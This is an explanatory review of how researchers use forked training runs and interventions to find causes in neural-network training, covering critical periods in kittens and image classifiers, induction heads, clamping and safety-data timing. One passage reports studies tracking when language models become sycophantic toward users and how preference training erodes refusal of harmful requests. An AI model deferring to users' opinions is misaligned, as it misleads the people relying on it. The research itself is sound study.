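- They replaced 0.09 per cent of the text with school mathematics problems. The model became much better at problems of that kind, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on.
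- They inserted passages about fictional things, as Chang and colleagues had done. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model's knowledge and adjusted how often the passages appeared. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of questions about them correctly.

The first of these is also a graded edit. The effect rises steadily as the number of repetitions increases from 4 to 144, which is hard to explain by anything except the repetitions.

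This design works only if the experiments don't affect each other. Suppose a model can learn to convert temperatures from either cookery pages or weather reports. One researcher removes the cookery pages, another removes the weather reports, and both measure that ability. Either change alone might lower the model's score by 5 correct answers, because the other source is still there, while both together might lower it by 50. In a shared run, each researcher would measure a drop of 50 and attribute it to their own change.

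Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution whichever of the others are present. They test for this with short forks before the main run begins. From one checkpoint, they train a separate branch on each experiment's data, at a higher concentration of about 1 per cent of the text, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments in every branch. For experiments i and j,

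influence of j on i = outcome i with only j's data added − outcome i with nothing added.

If this is near zero for every pair, the experiments probably don't interfere. One more branch receives the data from all the experiments at once, which can reveal effects that appear only in combination.

The researchers checked that the method could detect interference by applying it to standard tests where they expected some. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a related one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, although the method was unsuitable for one of them. The shared run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each used separate runs. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15 per cent and the original 55.51, so the experiments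 had done little harm to general performance.

These checks have gaps. The short forks all start from one checkpoint, and two experiments that don't interfere there might do so earlier in training or over a longer period. The same data can have a completely different effect when the network is in a different state, as the PaLM spikes showed. The researchers also trained each size of model only once, so they cannot directly measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the whole run.

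Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments in one run when one of them changes a large part of the data or when two target similar behaviours. Experiments on leaked answers and fictional governments can easily share a run. An experiment that removes every document mentioning either of two names needs its own run, because it can remove up to half of the text.

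## Does it matter when in training an experience comes?

A kitten that loses the use of one eye for a few weeks can end up with permanently poor vision in that eye, but closing an adult cat's eye has much less effect. Biologists call this vulnerable window a critical period. Researchers have looked for similar windows in neural networks by giving them poor or unusual data at different points in training. The results are hard to interpret because a network that gets the data later has already learned more, and it often has a lower learning rate and less training left.

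### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens and reopened it months later. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that the kittens saw very poorly with the reopened eye, and that most of the recorded neurons in their primary visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same procedure had a far weaker effect on an adult cat's neurons.

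Closing only one eye let the researchers compare the two eyes within each animal, since both send signals to the same brain at the same stage of development. But the eyes do not develop independently. When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, more than half the neurons still responded to both eyes, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. They concluded that neurons stop responding to a closed eye partly because it competes with the open one.

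To find out when kittens were vulnerable, researchers had to close one eye in kittens of different ages. *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1970) reported that susceptibility began suddenly near the start of the fourth week and stayed high until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks. In 1980 Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman measured more finely how susceptibility changed with age by depriving kittens of vision in one eye for 10 to 12 days, starting at different ages.

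Because each age needs different kittens, a curve of vulnerability against age joins results from animals with different histories.

### Networks trained on blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, ran a similar experiment on image classifiers. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each CIFAR-10 image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained networks first on these blurred images, then on clear images for 160 more epochs. The control network trained only on clear images, for 160 epochs.

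Networks trained on blurred images recovered if the blur was brief. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times its error. Their first layer also failed to learn detectors for fine detail, even after 160 epochs of training on clear images.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points in training. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm when it began much later.

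The kind of deficit also mattered. Networks that began training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels recovered fully once the team corrected the data. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real images from noise, but learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail. They compare training on noise to raising cats in the dark, which can prolong the cats' critical period.

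The effect of early blur also appeared in a ResNet, in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and in networks trained with Adam. It was larger in deeper networks.

To look for a cause, the team measured how strongly each network's predictions depended on its weights, using a quantity called the trace of the Fisher information:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is a training image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. In normal training, this quantity rose sharply and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. The harm done by a temporary period of blurred images followed much the same curve, depending on when the period came.

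Achille and colleagues also measured the Fisher information in each layer. It was normally highest in the middle layers, but in a network trained on blurred images until epoch 100, it was highest in the later layers and remained so after the images became clear. They conclude that the network had lost its ability to reorganise. The measurements are consistent with this, but they do not show that the change in Fisher information caused the loss.

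### What the blur experiments separate

In the first experiment, a network with a longer period of blur trains on more blurred images, and it has also trained for longer when the clear images arrive. Poor recovery might also result from a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. The rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so if it kept falling during the blur, a network blurred for 60 epochs began its clear training at 0.97⁶⁰, or about a sixth, of the starting rate. When Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate, the critical period was longer but did not disappear.

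The second experiment keeps the amount of blur constant. If the total length of training is also constant, later blur leaves the network less time to recover, but that should make later blur look more harmful, not less. The learning rate also matters, because late blur changes the weights less if the learning rate is low by then.

Forks from one clean parent run could separate these factors more completely:

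1. Train a network on clear images at a constant learning rate, saving the full training state at epochs 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 120.
2. From each checkpoint, train one branch on 40 epochs of blurred images, then on 160 epochs of clear ones.
3. From the same checkpoint, train a control branch on 200 epochs of clear images, using the same order and random numbers.
4. Subtract the control branch's error from the altered branch's error, and repeat the pair with new random numbers.

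| Factor | Blur from the start, for different lengths | 40-epoch blur, starting at different points | The proposed forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of blur | Differs | Same | Same |
| Clear training afterwards | Same | May differ | Same |
| Learning rate | Differs unless constant | Differs unless constant | Same |
| Clear training beforehand | None | Differs | Differs |

The control branch gets 40 more epochs of clear images than the altered one. A second control with only 160 epochs would show whether those extra epochs affect the result.

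The last row of the table remains a problem, because a network forked at epoch 80 has both taken more steps and learned more from clear images than one forked at epoch 20. To separate the effects of step count and experience, an experiment must compare networks that have taken the same number of steps but seen different data.

In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison while studying sudden overfitting in small language models with an added lookup table for short sequences of text. (The title refers to two loss curves separating on a graph, not to branches from a checkpoint.) In one run, the training data ran out and began to repeat at step 338. Soon afterwards, loss on the training text kept falling while loss on unseen text stopped improving or rose.

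A second run had twice as much text. At step 350 it was still training on new text, and the two losses remained close. They separated only after the text began to repeat at step 683. The runs had the same seed, model and learning-rate schedule, so repetition rather than step count explains the timing. In another run, which alternated 50 new batches with 50 repeated ones, the losses moved apart during the repeats and closer together when new text resumed.

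Networks first trained on noise or swapped labels recovered better than networks first trained on blurred images, even though they had also taken many steps before the data became normal. The number of steps alone therefore cannot explain the damage from blur.

### When one of two inputs is blurred

Achille and colleagues blurred all of their network's input, while Hubel and Wiesel usually left the kittens one good eye. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) came closer to the kitten experiments by giving a network two pathways, each receiving half of the image. They blurred the input to one pathway for the first part of training, then trained the network on normal images for 180 epochs.

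After a long enough period of blur, units near the network's output responded only to the pathway that had always been clear, and accuracy fell. The team attributes this to competition between the inputs, since a network that can already solve much of the task using one pathway has less to gain from the other. Also training networks to reconstruct one input from the other largely prevented the effect.

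Depth also mattered. In a mathematical analysis of simple linear networks, the researchers found that a single-layer network learns each input independently. With two layers, the inputs share weights, so removing one input can delay learning about another. A linear network eventually recovers, but the team's ordinary deep networks did not.

### Whether the last data leave a mark

Critical periods concern early experience, but developers of language models often save special data for the end of pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) examined whether this final stage has effects that ordinary tests miss. They forked OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and trained six branches on 500 million more, about 1 per cent of the earlier total. Each branch received a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text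 containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

All the branches then went through the same fine-tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the web and safety branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. The team then trained them further to give answers that people or other models preferred. This lowered the web branch's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety branch's by only 24.0.

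The same pattern appeared when the team instead used reinforcement learning to teach the branches to find greatest common divisors. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. The last pretraining data had left a difference between the branches that showed only after more training.

To test whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Recency could explain the difference, because when the safety text came first, the model was then trained on 500 million tokens of other text and may have partly lost what it had learned.

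Results from later forks are also evidence against the idea that the end of a long training run is an especially sensitive time. The table shows, for forks made after different amounts of pretraining, how much less refusal the safety branch lost than the web branch when both trained on the same 500 million tokens.

| Tokens before the fork | Final stretch as a share of earlier training | Reduction in refusal lost |
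|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The benefit shrank as the model got older, although the middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the final text making up a smaller share of training. Cutting the stretch to 5 million tokens at the 49-billion-token fork also nearly eliminated the benefit, which supports their explanation. A more direct test would use about 5 billion tokens of each kind of text at the 504-billion-token fork, restoring the share to 1 per cent. If the benefit returned to about 9 points, the model's age would probably not matter.

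In short forks, Bordt and Pawelczyk generally found no measurable effect when they changed 0.001 per cent of the new training tokens, but clear effects when they changed 0.1 per cent. A null result from a late fork may therefore mean only that the researchers changed too few tokens.

The branch with the safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse without making the model much better at recognising harm.

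Published checkpoints give weaker evidence about late data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks models' tendency to defer to a user's opinion or give in under pressure. In OLMo-3 7B, the sycophancy score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when instruction data entered the training mix late in pretraining. In Apertus, sycophancy stayed low through 15 trillion tokens and rose only during fine-tuning. In K2-Horizon, it was present from the first available checkpoint. Sycophancy can appear at very different points in training, and in the first two models it rose when the kind of data changed. To show that the instruction data caused the rise, researchers would need to compare forks trained with and without it.

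### Older networks memorise more

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that later checkpoints were better at memorising new text, which would not be expected if networks simply became less able to learn with age. They forked two sizes of Pythia at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. The control branch continued on the original data, while the altered branch was also trained on passages published after Pythia's training data had been collected.

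The optimiser's averages were missing, so before these forks the team rebuilt them by training on a million examples with a fresh optimiser. They repeated each new passage 40 times for the smaller model and 20 times for the larger one. They then gave the model part of the passage and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches.

Later checkpoints are also better at predicting ordinary text, so they may have less to memorise. To test this, Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each passage, leaving little structure to predict. Models generally memorised the shuffled passages less well, but later checkpoints still did better than earlier ones, so better prediction of ordinary text cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that models may also learn general ways of storing arbitrary text, perhaps from training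 on text such as web addresses.

This is consistent with the blur results. A network can probably memorise a passage using features it already has, but to recover from early blur it needs detectors for fine detail that it never developed.

### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text judged safe. Three others started with the same kind of text, and after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training the team added data such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger.

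The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started on the data 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training were generally the safest. After further training on mathematics, a start at about 20 per cent worked best. Another method, SafeBeam, drops possible continuations when the model predicts that a special marker for harmful content will come next. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data and markers from the beginning usually worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. Against attacks using specially optimised text, however, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20 or 60 per cent.

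These experiments do not separate timing from amount. A model that starts seeing safety data at 0 per cent of training can encounter it over 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60 per cent has 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but a moderate amount could still work best regardless of when it comes.

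To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, researchers could fork a model at several points during its training on safe text, give each branch the same number of safety tokens over the same number of steps, and then train all the branches equally on safe text before testing them. They could then vary the number of safety tokens at one of those points.

### No critical period for a second language

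People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. Adults who stop using their first language rarely forget it, while young children can lose theirs almost completely. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) lists these two effects and a third, the difficulty of fully acquiring any first language after early childhood. The third effect is hard to study in computer models.

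Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for the first two in language models. Some models trained on two languages at once, and others finished one before starting the other. In the main comparisons, every model made six passes through 600 million tokens of each language, so both groups had the same exposure.

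Models that learned English second ended up at least as good at English as models that learned both languages together. They also rapidly forgot their first language once training on it stopped, unlike human adults. Extending training to 48 passes per language still did not produce a critical period, although the team ran each version of that experiment only once.

Both human-like effects appeared when the researchers deliberately made the models harder to change. After training on the first language, they used

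total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty,

where the penalty discouraged changes to weights that mattered for the first language. A larger λ protected the first language but made the second harder to learn. The team set λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both, so this result shows a trade-off and does not predict how strong the effects should be in people.

The null result counts against the claim that any successful learner must develop a critical period for language simply by learning. But the models started the second language with a new optimiser, which may have made them easier to change than if training had continued without a break.

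It also shows that the blur result doesn't extend to every early experience. German and English have much in common, so a model that learns German first can reuse much of what it learned when it moves to English. A classifier trained on blurred images, however, learns to ignore detail it will later need. The harm from early training may therefore depend on whether the model learned something that interferes with later learning.

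### Do networks and animals have critical periods for the same reason?

Achille and colleagues compared their curves for networks trained on blurred images with Olson and Freeman's results from kittens, and the shapes are similar. The networks have none of the biochemical controls that biologists use to explain critical periods in animals, so Achille and colleagues argue that critical periods can arise from the way a system processes information, whether it is a brain or a network.

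Their experiments show that a network can have something like a critical period without any biochemical timer. Critical periods in animals could have a similar explanation, but the experiments don't establish that they do. The two curves also measure different things, the accuracy lost by networks with blurred input and the number of neurons in a kitten's visual cortex that lost their connection to one eye. The team used data from kittens with one eye closed because there was not enough data on cataracts. Epochs have no natural conversion to weeks, so a match in shape is weak evidence of a shared cause. Many systems that learn quickly and then slow down might produce a similar curve.

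The causes differ too. A kitten's susceptibility begins suddenly in its fourth week, and *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* reviews the extensive research on the biochemical mechanisms that open and close the susceptible period. Competition between the eyes is important in kittens, but Achille and colleagues' network had only one input and still showed lasting harm. Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway network is a closer match in this respect, although it also lacks the biochemical mechanisms.

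The language experiments show that similar outcomes can have different causes. Constantinescu and colleagues produced human-like effects by adding a penalty partway through training, while the networks trained on blurred images were permanently impaired without one. An observer who saw only the final scores could not tell which kind of network had produced them.

Achille and colleagues say they do not mean to present networks as valid models of the brain. They suggest investigating whether losing connections makes animbals' brains less able to reorganise or is a result of that change. To test for a shared cause, researchers would have to change the suspected cause in both animals and networks and see whether the critical period moved or disappeared in each.

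## How can reruns show that one internal structure causes another to form?

If checkpoints show that structure A formed in a network shortly before ability B appeared, A may have made B possible, or an earlier change may have led to both. Checkpoints from more runs may not be enough to tell which happened, because a common cause could produce the same order every time. Researchers therefore block, delay or speed up the formation of A during training and see what happens to B.

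In her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra urged researchers to study a network's training history as well as the trained network. As Barez and colleagues summarise her argument, people who examine only the final checkpoint may misjudge what a structure does or where it came from.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Much of this research concerns induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. An attention layer in a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, and passes on information mainly from those with high weights. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" comes up again, an induction head gives a high weight to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

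This normally takes two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token, so the earlier "Potter" carries a record of "Harry". The induction head in a later layer then attends to a token whose record matches the current token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly. In the same short period of training, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict what follows. The team measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The timing suggested that induction heads caused the improvement, but something else might have caused both changes.

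Olsson and colleagues tested this idea by making induction heads easier to form. Their "smeared key" design builds information about the preceding token into the attention calculation, so a single layer can form an induction head. If induction heads produce in-context learning, one-layer models should acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner. Both happened. This is good evidence that the difficulty of forming induction heads had limited in-context learning, at least as the team measured it. However, the design gives every head information about the preceding token, so it might also have helped in ways unrelated to induction.

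### Holding parts of a network fixed while it trains

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues intervened more precisely in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They used a method they called clamping, which borrows an idea from optogenetics, the control of neurons with light. Clamping fixes some of a network's activations (the numbers its parts pass to one another) throughout training, while the rest of the network trains as usual.

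The network was small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. It had only two attention layers, with eight heads each. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed between sequences, so the network could not memorise them and had to use the label shown earlier in the sequence.

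At first, accuracy was stuck at 50 per cent because the network had learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and induction heads formed at the same time.

Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts of the circuit were of little use without one another. A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this could produce a sudden drop. Suppose training has to bring the product of three numbers, a, b and c, to 1, with

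loss = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because b and c are small. The loss hardly moves until all three have grown, and then it falls quickly. If a researcher clamps b and c at 1, a changes at the rate 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, about 90 times as fast. The loss then falls smoothly from the beginning.

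The same method can show whether part of a real circuit forms smoothly once the others are in place. The team used the strongest second-layer head on its own and divided the circuit into three subcircuits:

- **Previous token:** a first-layer head attends to the preceding token and copies it forward.
- **Matching:** the second-layer head finds the label whose record matches the current character.
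- **Copying:** the second-layer head passes that label to the output.

| What the team clamped | How they did it | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention only | Made one head always attend to the preceding token | A similar plateau and drop |
| Previous token | Calculated second-layer attention from perfect information about preceding tokens | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
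| Previous token and matching | Made the second-layer head attend only to the correct label | A smooth fall with no plateau |
| Copying | Used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous token and copying | Combined the two clamps above | A nearly smooth fall |

The sudden drop therefore doesn't require any part of the circuit to form suddenly. Matching and copying each formed more or less smoothly when the other parts were already working. In ordinary training, all the parts have to develop together, and improving one helps little until the others have improved too. Earlier research had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

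Clamping also showed that unclamped runs can have much the same delay for different reasons. Using either more characters or more labels delayed the drop in loss. With the other parts clamped, more characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Singh and colleagues could see that copying forms smoothly on its own only by supplying perfect matching from the start of training. When they instead took checkpoints from an ordinary run, corrected the attention pattern in each one and measured the loss, copying seemed to appear suddenly. This was because copying had developed alongside an unfinished matching circuit, which affected when copying could improve.

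The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave inconsistent results. When they gave a new network a first layer that had already learned the task, the second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same random initialization. Different networks can represent the same information in different ways, so a second layer may have to learn to use the output of a first layer taken from another network.

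### Does clamping create unnatural networks?

Ordinary training would never produce a network with random weights and one perfect attention head, so what happens around that head might be weak evidence of how induction heads normally form.

A clamp can lead a network to a circuit that it would not otherwise have learned. In one experiment, the team forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network still learned the task smoothly by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. The researchers sometimes saw this solution in ordinary training when there were only two possible labels, but not when there were more. Clamps that might seem helpful can also interfere with learning. Making one first-layer head attend to the preceding token changed little, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely.

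Two of their results make the main conclusion more credible. As they weakened the clamped head's preference for the correct label, the loss curve changed gradually from a smooth fall to the usual plateau and drop, so the result did not depend on perfect attention. The subcircuits also accounted for delays in runs without any clamp. Other clamping experiments would benefit from a similar check, since an explanation of ordinary training should predict something about unclamped runs.

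### Delay, prevention and removal

Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, repeating this for each head from the same starting weights. Every head eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but the loss dropped later than in the full network. The other heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it. If the team had stopped the runs too early, they might have concluded that a single head could not learn the task. A claim that blocking A prevents B therefore has to state how long the network was trained with A blocked.

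Switching off any one head after training made almost no difference, except for the strongest, and even without that one the network was about 98 per cent accurate. When the team removed all the second-layer heads except one, Head 2, accuracy fell to 75 per cent. Yet Head 2 could do the task almost perfectly if it was trained alone from the beginning. In the full network, it had developed alongside stronger heads and was never needed to do the whole task.

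So removing a part after training, which tests whether the finished network depends on it, can give a different answer from blocking it during training:

| | B develops when A is blocked during training | B does not develop when A is blocked during training |
|---|---|---|
| **B survives when researchers remove A afterwards** | B does not need A | B needed A only while it was forming |
| **B fails when researchers remove A afterwards** | This network uses A, but others can learn B without it | B uses A, and may also have needed it to form |

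Some structures may be necessary during training but not afterwards. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ranadive and colleagues on selective neurons, which respond mainly to particular kinds of input. That work found that these neurons are necessary only for a time, early in training. Removing them from a finished network would give the false impression that they had never mattered.

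The bottom right cell of the table is ambiguous. If B cannot work without A, a network trained without A will fail at B even if everything else B needs has formed normally. Researchers could test whether B needs A to form or only to work by supplying A after training. If B worked at once, the other parts it needs must have developed without A.

The effect of disrupting a model's internal state can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again as the one giving something away. The model should predict that Mary receives it. At step 2,000, a model with 160 million weights tended to choose the repeated name. Disrupting its internal state at the second mention reversed this preference, which improved its answers. The trained model strongly preferred the correct name, and the same disruption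 made its performance worse. Testing only one of these checkpoints would have given a misleading picture of what that internal state did throughout training.

### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues asked whether an attention pattern helps models learn grammar. They used BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern appeared abruptly in all three runs, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

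Among 25 published BERT models trained from different seeds, however, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with skill at grammar. This is weak evidence against a causal role, because a model might need the pattern only up to some threshold, which all 25 models could have passed. To test whether it was needed, the team changed the training loss to

total loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically connected words.

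A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs of each kind. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test.

| Treatment of the pattern | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar score | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
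| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training removed the abrupt improvement in grammar. Barez and colleagues call this a delay, while Chen and colleagues call it prevention. "Prevention" fits better up to step 300,000, because the gap in grammar scores had not closed by then. The models still scored above chance, however, so they must have learned some grammar in other ways. The size of the gap is uncertain because the standard errors of the later scores were as high as 5 percentage points.

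The models in which the team encouraged the pattern had even higher loss than the suppressed models, but their grammar scores did not suffer. This suggests that the penalty did not hurt grammar by damaging the model in general. A narrower side effect is harder to rule out. Grammatically connected words are often close together, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words, so the penalty may have removed more than its target, as with the large data edits described earlier. A useful control would penalise attention to nearby words that have no grammatical connection. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause might be something closely associated with the pattern instead of the pattern itself.

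The penalty also leaves open whether models need the pattern to acquire grammatical knowledge or only to use it. Models trained with the penalty throughout still lacked the pattern when the researchers tested them, so they may have acquired the knowledge but been unable to use it.

The researchers also lifted the penalty partway through training. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the models had a slightly lower loss at step 100,000, though this advantage had gone by step 300,000. With longer suppression, the pattern formed later and more weakly, and eventually it no longer appeared abruptly. Whenever the pattern did appear, the improvement in grammar came after it. This is stronger causal evidence than the order of events in a single ordinary run, because changing when the pattern formed also changed when grammar improved.

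At around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to improve in a different way, apparently by relying more on distant words. Models that had gone through this stage did not later develop the usual attention pattern, and those released from the penalty partway through it ended up worst. Models released later had less time to recover by step 100,000, so the team also compared all the models exactly 50,000 steps after release and found much the same results.

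### When networks find another way

An animal with a deleted gene sometimes looks normal because other genes compensate for the loss. Networks can compensate in a similar way, so if B still forms when A is blocked, the reason may be only that something else replaced A.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* when they tried to stop language models from copying repeated text. They first penalised the attention pattern of induction heads on sequences of random tokens. The models learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text. When the team applied the penalty to the training text, the pattern weakened, but the models learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead.

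The researchers also reset induction heads to random weights whenever they appeared. A model with 160 million weights then formed about three times as many of these heads as usual. When the researchers also cleared the optimiser's memory for those heads, training got stuck on relearning them.

These attempts failed because copying still lowered the loss. Şahin and colleagues therefore developed a method called Hapax, which excludes from the loss any token that the model could predict by copying. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, for example, the loss does not include "Potter" when it follows a later "Harry". Hapax excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens in the training data from the loss.

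They trained models with 1 billion weights in this way and tested whether they could repeat random sequences. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7 per cent of the time and the Hapax model 13.3 per cent. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 per cent. The Hapax model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the team excluded, not how many. Of the ordinary model's 128 heads, 12 matched repeated text very strongly at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model.

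The team then tested in-context learning that copying alone cannot achieve. For example, a prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then give Egypt, and the model should answer Cairo. Across 34 tasks of this kind, the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent and the Hapax model 19.5. When the researchers excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 per cent and the Hapax model rose to 22.1. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. Results were similar for models with 2.8 billion weights, where the ordinary model scored 18.4 per cent and the Hapax model 30.3 when the answer was not in the prompt.

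So in these models, the sudden formation of many induction heads was not necessary for this kind of in-context learning. Induction heads might still contribute, since Hapax weakened them without eliminating them. A stricter version that excluded just over half of all tokens reduced copying further, and it did worse than the ordinary model on most of the standard tests that showed a clear difference. But when answers were excluded from the examples, it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a clear difference.

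This seems to conflict with the smeared-key experiment, in which in-context learning appeared earlier when induction was made easier, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on early and late tokens, and a model has more opportunities to copy at late tokens. When Şahin and colleagues applied the same measure only to tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. Induction heads may well cause the jump in copying without causing the other abilities also called in-context learning.

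*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of compensation in the opposite direction. Its 1.7-billion-weight models have a built-in component for copying. In one test, the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, yet these models copied better than the standard ones. Induction heads seem to form in large numbers when copying is useful and no other part of the network does it.

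Besides B, a blocking experiment therefore has to measure whether A is really absent and whether the network can still do what A normally does. By the first measurement, Şahin and colleagues' penalty on the training text worked, but the second showed that the network could still copy. Even if they had then found in-context learning unaffected, they could not have concluded anything about whether it needs copying.

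### Helping a structure to form

Researchers can also make a structure form sooner by choosing what a network trains on. Şahin and colleagues describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026) on a language model with 3 million weights, in which making some tokens count more in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) applies this idea to longer training by starting with 1.2 billion tokens selected to help a particular circuit develop. After 100 billion tokens, the resulting model was still better at predicting mathematics and code, though not web pages, than a model trained on the same text in a mixed order. In separate experiments on a model with 350 million weights, early training of this kind also made it easier for the model to store information later. The comparison with mixed-order training shows that the order of the data mattered,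 but it is weaker evidence that the circuit was responsible, because the selected text may have taught the model other useful things early on.

One structure can help another form even if the two later compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the task with handwritten characters but kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the network could either look up the label in the sequence or remember it. The network first learned to look labels up, and much later switched to recalling a character's usual label if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

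The team put the fully trained network's second layer into earlier checkpoints. After the initial stage of learning, this hardly changed the network's behaviour at any checkpoint, so the two strategies must have shared that layer. The switch between them came from changes in the first layer. The team also found that the network learned quickly to look labels up only if the slower strategy, recall, was developing at the same time. The developing recall strategy therefore helped lookup to emerge, although a series of checkpoints might have suggested that lookup helped recall, because lookup dominated first.

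## How far does a result from one run's forks carry over to other runs?

Suppose the researcher studying temperature conversion makes twelve pairs of forks at step 500, and in every pair the branch without the cookery pages gets about 39 fewer questions right than its control. This is strong evidence that the pages mattered in that run, but much weaker evidence that language models generally learn the conversion from cookery pages, because all twelve pairs share the same first 500 steps. A run with different starting weights or a different data order might have learned more from weather reports.

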